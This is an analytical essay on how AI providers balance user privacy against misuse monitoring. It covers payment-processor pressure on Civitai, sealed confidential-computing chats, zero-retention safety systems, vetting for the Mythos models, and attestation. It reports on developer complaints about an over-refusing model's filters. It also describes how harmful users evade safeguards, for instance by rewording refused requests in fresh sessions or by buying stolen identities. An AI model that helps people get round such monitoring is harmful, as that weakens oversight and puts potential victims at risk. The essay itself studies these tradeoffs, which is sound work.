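Without card payments, Civitai turned to gift cards and cryptocurrency. The number of people who bought its credits fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. In October, Civitai split into two sites. Civitai Green accepts cards and has no sexual content. The original site still allows sexual content, but users have to pay for those images by means other than cards, because the free credits they earn on the site no longer cover them.

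Payment firms therefore produced something close to a separating equilibrium. People who want ordinary images can pay with a card, while people who want sexual ones have to use a less convenient method. Nobody has published data on who left, but casual customers were probably more likely to give up than determined ones. If so, the customers who remained on the original site were a less ordinary group than before. Civitai, however, expects fewer harmful users because people can no longer use free credits to test harmful requests against its safety systems.

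Payment processors can also put pressure on several competitors at once. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, a site similar to Civitai, restricted pornography and models of celebrities because of the same pressure. Users who left Civitai so they could keep using this content had one fewer alternative.

However, payment firms respond to what is visible and embarrassing, which is not the same as what is harmful. They can easily discover that a site hosts pornography, but would have trouble discovering that a text service's customers write phishing emails. Their pressure also affects lawful work made without AI. In September 2026, pixivFANBOX, where fans pay Japanese artists, suspended sexual and violent fiction, including years-old posts, over concerns raised by payment processors, according to Amber V's *Japanese artists on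 pixivFANBOX face suspensions of sexual and violent fiction* (2026).

In the unravelling example, L rose only with the harm the harmful user did. A payment ban instead makes the service harder for everyone to use. If an uncensored service can no longer take card payments, its erotica writers may leave long before its fraudsters do.

Removal from an app store has a similar effect, because it makes a service harder to find. App stores can also pass on government demands that have nothing to do with harm, as Apple did with Maple AI in China. Companies that rent out computers have less influence over small providers, which can usually move to another host.

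### Uniform rules and the limits set by open models

A law that required the same safeguards of every provider would end the prisoner's dilemma, because no provider could gain by loosening them. In the example, both companies would earn $10 million instead of $8 million. This gives large providers a reason to support such a law. Kireyev and Vitorino point to another, less admirable reason, which is that uniform moderation would take away their weaker rivals' main advantage.

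Tsoy also finds that minimum safety standards raise investment in safety, or at least don't lower it, though a very strict standard could make the provider leave the market. The finding depends on perfect enforcement, which is unrealistic for a market with many small hosts in different countries.

The drawbacks of uniform rules depend on what they cover. If they applied to every topic on which providers now differ, writers of erotica and biologists with harmless questions could not switch to a more permissive provider when the common rule was too strict. A narrower law could require providers to refuse only openly harmful requests. In the tests by Weidener and colleagues, most models already refused nearly all of these, while Mistral Large 3 refused almost none. Such a law would close the largest gap between providers and leave them free to compete on lawful requests. However, someone would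 still have to decide which requests are openly harmful, and offenders often disguise their requests.

Rules for hosted services can do little about models that people run themselves. Open models are still weaker than the best hosted ones, at least at hacking. According to NIST, the open model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. A harmful user who loses access to the best hosted models therefore loses some capability, but that loss shrinks each time a better open model appears.

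Open models would also change the unravelling example. The harmful user was willing to pay $400 a month because he had no good alternative. If he could run a similar model at home, he might pay only $50 for the convenience of a hosted one. The mixed service would still collapse once L passed about $252, but he would not stay and pay $300, so the hosted service would close. The 99 ordinary users would lose it, while he would carry on at home, where no provider pays for the harm he does.

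## Can a provider sell privacy without becoming a refuge for harmful users?

A provider can keep its staff from reading conversations and still run a model that refuses to write ransomware. This would satisfy most people who want privacy but offer little to someone other assistants have refused. Meta has offered roughly this combination since May 2026 in Incognito Chat, a mode of its AI assistant on WhatsApp and in the Meta AI app. Meta says it can't see these conversations and doesn't save them by default (Chan, 2026, *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats*). When a user asks about a harmful topic, the assistant offers helpful information if it can, then refuses, and eventually stops answering.

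A model can refuse a harmful request using only the current conversation, and a separate filter can also work without a human reading that conversation. The filter could run on the user's phone, though a skilled user might disable it there, or on the provider's server, inside hardware that prevents the provider from seeing the conversation.

### How a server can answer messages its owner cannot read

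End-to-end encryption works for messages between two people because only their devices need to decrypt them. An AI model has to process the text of a message to answer it, so the provider's server would normally hold a readable copy. Confidential computing avoids this by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer whose memory the hardware encrypts and isolates from the rest of the system and its administrators.

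The Stanford protocol that the Human Rights Foundation described to dissidents is a simple example. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains how it works:

1. The user's device and the sealed environment agree on a secret key for this session only.
2. The environment proves that it is a genuine chip running in its sealed mode. This proof is called remote attestation.
3. The device encrypts and signs each message, and adds a one-time number so that nobody can intercept the message and send it again.
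4. The environment decrypts the message and runs the model on it without letting the text out.

With a fairly large model and a long input, the protection added less than 1% to the waiting time. A private service therefore doesn't have to be noticeably slower, so ordinary users have one less reason to avoid it.

Commercial systems also let a user's device verify the server's software. Barczentewicz reports in *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* that before a phone sends anything to the service, it checks that the server is running a program whose fingerprint appears in a public log. The request then passes through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address from Meta, and anonymous credentials stop Meta from linking the request to a named person.

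Apple introduced a similar system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for requests too demanding for its phones and computers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announces that some of this work now runs in Google's data centres under the same rules, which include storing nothing and giving no administrator special access. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system that keeps its own staff out even in an emergency. Confer, a smaller rival, is an open-source assistant from Moxie Marlinspike, creator of the Signal messenger. Goodin's *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did* (2026) reports that Confer aims to keep conversations unreadable to its operator, hackers and the police.

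### What the provider gives up

A sealed service has trouble recognising someone who keeps retrying a refused request. Closing the app or locking the phone ends an Incognito session and erases its context, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026). Someone the assistant has stopped answering can presumably reword the request in a new session, where the model has no access to the first attempt.

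Limits on use can slow an attacker without revealing who the person is. In Google's system, one server checks the user's device and gives it an anonymous token, and the server that runs the model sees only the token. If an attacker needed 500 attempts to trick the model and the tokens allowed 50 requests a day, the attack would take ten days. But the limit would apply equally to a student who asks 50 questions about chemistry homework.

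The provider also can no longer see plans that someone spreads over several conversations. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI executive Aleah Houze gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or which security tools could detect it. Each question could come from an employee doing legitimate work, but together they might indicate an attack.

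Investigators can't go back over old conversations in a sealed service either. In *OpenAI report reveals it scans chats to stop spies and criminals*, Çıtak (2025) describes OpenAI's October 2025 report that it had used automated tools and human reviewers to disrupt more than 40 malicious networks. If the service had been sealed, those reviewers would have had no text to help them connect the accounts or justify a ban.

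Evidence about the provider's own conduct disappears too. eWeek's *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* reports that Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, supports private AI conversations but warned of a lack of accountability for what the AI tells people. Users can take screenshots of bad advice, but people whom a user attacks with the AI's help usually have no such record.

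### Looking for patterns without reading the text

Anthropic tried to keep this evidence with a 30-day retention rule for its strongest models, which business customers disliked. In August 2026 the company called the rule essential but predicted "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. Competitors didn't follow, and about a week later OpenAI announced that it expected to continue offering its most advanced models to businesses without keeping their data. On 1 September Anthropic said that eligible business customers could use its new model, Claude Fable 5.1, without retention. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes the change to pressure from customers.

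This is a case of competition weakening a safeguard, though both companies offered a replacement. OpenAI describes its replacement, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The text of conversations stays on the customer's own computers, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems compare related conversations and look for signs of misuse. If they find any, the customer gets a full alert, while OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity. OpenAI can then decide whether to act against the account, and the customer can appeal by sharing the text. The main exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI still keeps for human review because the law requires it to report them.

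Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, also stores the text with the customer. The alerts go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a company that wants this privacy therefore has to pay its own staff to review them. Anthropic planned to phase the system in from the autumn and let eligible customers go without retention in the meantime, so it accepted, at least for a while, a gap that it had said it needed to close. The gap was only partial, because Anthropic still keeps the results from its safety classifiers under its agreements to store no text. It could count an account's warnings but not reread the text that caused them.

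Both designs should work well when the customer is honest and the harmful user is an employee or someone who has stolen a password. A bank would want to investigate an alert that someone is using one of its AI accounts to plan a break-in. But a fraudster who registers a company to buy access would ignore alerts about his own use. OpenAI's design deals with him better than one that relies on the customer alone, because OpenAI also learns that something is wrong.

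Appeals are harder to solve. A security team and an intruder can trigger the same warning, and a reviewer who sees only "cyberattack, high severity" can't tell them apart. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds the company's privacy infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems of such systems.

Neither design covers people who use ChatGPT or Claude on a personal plan. OpenAI's long-term plan for ChatGPT includes encrypting messages on the user's device so that even OpenAI can't read them. The company says automated systems would look for safety problems, and that only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a human reviewer.

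### Checking who the customer is

A provider can also screen people before giving them access to its most dangerous capabilities. An identity check, an application form or a high price makes a service less attractive, but improves the mix of customers only if it deters a larger share of harmful users than of ordinary ones. The table shows how an identity check could change the mix for the hypothetical service in the earlier examples, which had 1,980 ordinary customers and 400 harmful ones.

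| Who leaves because of the check | Ordinary customers | Harmful customers | Harmful share | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no check) | 1,980 | 400 | 17% | 20 |
| Half of each group | 990 | 200 | 17% | 20 |
| 10% of ordinary and 90% of harmful users | 1,782 | 40 | 2% | 2 |
| 30% of ordinary and 10% of harmful users | 1,386 | 360 | 21% | 26 |

In the bottom row, the service has fewer harmful customers than before, but they make up a larger share of its customers. This could easily happen to a service that sells privacy, because its ordinary customers are people who dislike giving their names. Harmful users should dislike it even more, since avoiding stored logs was worth $2,000 to the fraudster in the earlier example. But the check costs him only $50 if he can buy a stolen identity at that price and the provider accepts it.

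Other people can also pass the check on his behalf. The Human Rights Foundation welcomed a marketplace called Routstr, which lets people use leading models under a pseudonym and pay with anonymous electronic cash. The company that runs the model may still record the questions, but it doesn't learn who asked them, which protects a fraudster as much as a dissident.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want AI companies to have incentives to detect and prevent malicious use, much as DNA synthesis firms check orders for known pathogens and refuse to supply them. But they class validating customers' identity information as a "wicked" problem, one that engineers can't solve once and for all.

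A screen is harder to cheat if it requires something that a criminal can't easily buy, such as an employer with a long record in computer security. Anthropic screens customers for its Mythos models this way. Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable, which is available to everyone, but it lacks some of Fable's extra safeguards on hacking and biology and is only for vetted customers. Anthropic released Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 with about 50 partners. By June, the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic kept the same division in September, when it made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases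 new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

Screening only the users who want a particular ability affects far fewer people than screening everyone. Suppose an identity check puts off 10% of the ordinary users who face it. If all 99,000 ordinary users in the earlier example had to pass it, 9,900 would leave. If only the 2% who needed the model's advanced hacking skills had to pass it, the check would put off 198, and they could still use the ordinary model for everything else.

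This works only if the ordinary model doesn't refuse too much. Anthropic expected Fable 5's filters to act in fewer than 5% of sessions, but they were a major complaint among developers. The founder of a company that routes requests between models said they were one reason its users wanted to rely less on Claude. Axios reports that with Fable 5.1, Anthropic promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users. Removing needless interventions gives lawful users less reason to look for an uncensored service, and it doesn't make Mythos any easier to get.

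Vetting still excludes some people who have good reasons for wanting access. A freelance researcher may have the skills but no organisation to apply through. A dissident who suspects that her government has put spyware on her phone needs the kind of help that Fable restricts, but can't safely send her passport to get it. A vetted human rights group could examine the phone for her if she can reach one. For the riskiest abilities, excluding these people is probably justified, because they are few and a single intruder can harm thousands. Identity checks are much harder to justify for ordinary chat, where they would exclude far more people and prevent less harm.

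### Can customers check the promise?

Most customers can't tell whether a provider really keeps no data, which gives dishonest sellers an advantage. Akerlof described the same problem in the used-car market, where sellers also know more than buyers. Suppose customers would pay $11.20 a month, the average value Zou's respondents placed on avoiding human review, for a promise they knew was true, and that keeping that promise costs an honest seller $5 per customer a month, while a dishonest seller spends nothing. If half the sellers are honest, the promise is worth $5.60 to a customer who can't tell them apart. An honest seller then makes $0.60 per customer and a dishonest one makes $5.60, so more dishonest sellers enter. Once fewer than about 45% are honest, customers will pay less than $5 and the honest sellers leave.

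ANOM's customers did not learn that the FBI ran their phone network until the FBI announced it. Attestation is meant to let customers find out before an announcement like that. It proves which program a server is running, but someone still has to examine that program. Apple publishes all the software for Private Cloud Compute and gives researchers access to working servers. It also offers rewards of $50,000 to $1 million for serious flaws, according to SecurityWeek.

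Other companies' systems have been harder for outsiders to check. When Google launched its system, it published fingerprints of the programs, but its servers verified one another against Google's internal records, and Google planned to let outside experts inspect the evidence only later. Meta relies on a public log to show that it hasn't secretly changed its software. In May 2026 the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of that log and found 30 still at their starting point and 10 that had never started. TechRepublic notes that this raised doubts about the outside check but didn't show that Meta could read anyone's messages.

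A smaller service can attest honestly and still prove less than its customers think. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar (2026) traced the attestation for private AI requests that go through Venice.ai. The gateway assembled its code each time it started, so the attestation didn't record exactly which program ran. It also wouldn't have revealed whether an administrator's login key was present. On Venice's route, the system recorded the result of a later check but didn't block the request if the check failed. Bednar still concludes that the attestation gives users substantially more evidence than they would have without it.

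Audits by paid experts cover some of what attestation misses. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) explains that Google hired the security firm to review the design of its system and some of its components. The auditors found that, under certain conditions, the timing of traffic through the relay could reveal who a user was. Google considered the risk low because so many people use the system at once, according to The Hacker News (2025). The audit report, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues' *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (2025), warns that NCC Group's services do not guarantee a system's security. An audit also describes a system at only one point in time, and the company may change the system afterward.

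The hardware also has weaknesses. Barczentewicz, who admires Meta's design, lists unencrypted connections between its AI chips and possible attacks that the processor's maker doesn't promise to prevent. Another supporter of the technology, writing in Unmitigated Risk (2026), says researchers find more vulnerabilities every year and the infrastructure for attestation doesn't work at scale. Apple tries to limit the damage by requiring proof from at least two independent manufacturers for the most sensitive components. Exploiting these flaws generally takes skill and money, so they matter less to someone with an embarrassing medical question than to someone an intelligence agency is looking for.

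Better verification would help harmful users too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a no-log promise is false. For an ordinary customer who values privacy at $11.20, the doubt costs $1.12 a month. For the fraudster who would lose $2,000 if the service kept logs, it costs $200, which may be enough to make him use a weaker model at home. Reliable attestation removes the doubt for both. This is a good reason to combine verifiable privacy with refusals, since without them the fraudster would get help with his fraud and proof that no logs are kept.

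Attestation could in principle prove that the refusals exist as well. If the fingerprint covered the model and its filter, a regulator could confirm that every conversation passed through both without having to read any of them. Some current systems don't provide this proof. The attestation that Bednar examined didn't cover the model's weights, so a customer couldn't confirm which model was answering or whether it was censored.

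### How much privacy should users have?

The strongest case for sealed conversations concerns people who would otherwise say nothing. Barczentewicz argues that a person who doesn't feel safe asking about a worrying symptom may not ask, and so may miss information that could help, but he gives no figures for how often this happens. Zou's respondents cared more about human review when the task was sensitive, which shows discomfort but doesn't show that they held back questions. A company's discretion can't fully reassure such a person, because a court can order the company to preserve or hand over whatever it holds. A court ordered OpenAI to preserve data in the New York Times's lawsuit against it. Meta's design leaves no conversation on its servers, although The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* notes that no court has yet tested it against a subpoena.

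Defenders of monitoring can reply that even doctors and lawyers don't promise complete secrecy. OpenAI wants the law to protect conversations with AI as it protects those with doctors and lawyers, but with exceptions for threats to life, plans to harm others and disasters such as a massive cyberattack. A human would read only the conversations that an automated system flagged for these reasons, and everyone else would keep their privacy.

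Barczentewicz objects that users can't know in advance which words will trigger a flag, since a classifier's output changes with the phrasing and with each update. Even a good classifier would also make many mistakes. If it flagged 90% of the 1,000 harmful users in the earlier population and 2% of the 99,000 ordinary ones, it would flag 900 harmful users and 1,980 ordinary ones. More than two-thirds of the people whose conversations a human reviewer read would have done nothing wrong. Reviewers are useful because they can clear those 1,980 before anyone bans or reports them. A sealed service doesn't need reviewers for that, since the worst a mistaken flag can do is deny someone an answer.

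The best argument for monitoring is that the victims of serious misuse never agreed to the risk. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that capable AI could help terrorists make biological weapons or attack power grids. Privacy advocates can answer that such people will use open-weight models at home, so monitoring catches mainly the careless and reduces everyone else's privacy. This answer is convincing for phishing emails, because a mediocre model writes them well enough. It is weaker for the most advanced hacking, where open models still trail the best hosted ones and an offender who switches gets a less capable model.

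The arguments therefore support setting rules according to what a model can do. A provider can reasonably offer sealed conversations to anyone, without asking for a name, if the model is a general assistant that firmly refuses harmful requests. A model that can break into a company's network should be available only to vetted customers, with a system that looks for patterns across their requests. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved towards this for businesses, while Meta has gone furthest for the general public.

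However, sorting by ability doesn't address threats that need no special ability. The Florida woman who allegedly told Claude she would attack a sheriff's office wasn't asking for help with anything difficult. In a sealed chat, the model could have urged her to talk to someone, but nobody would have alerted the deputies.
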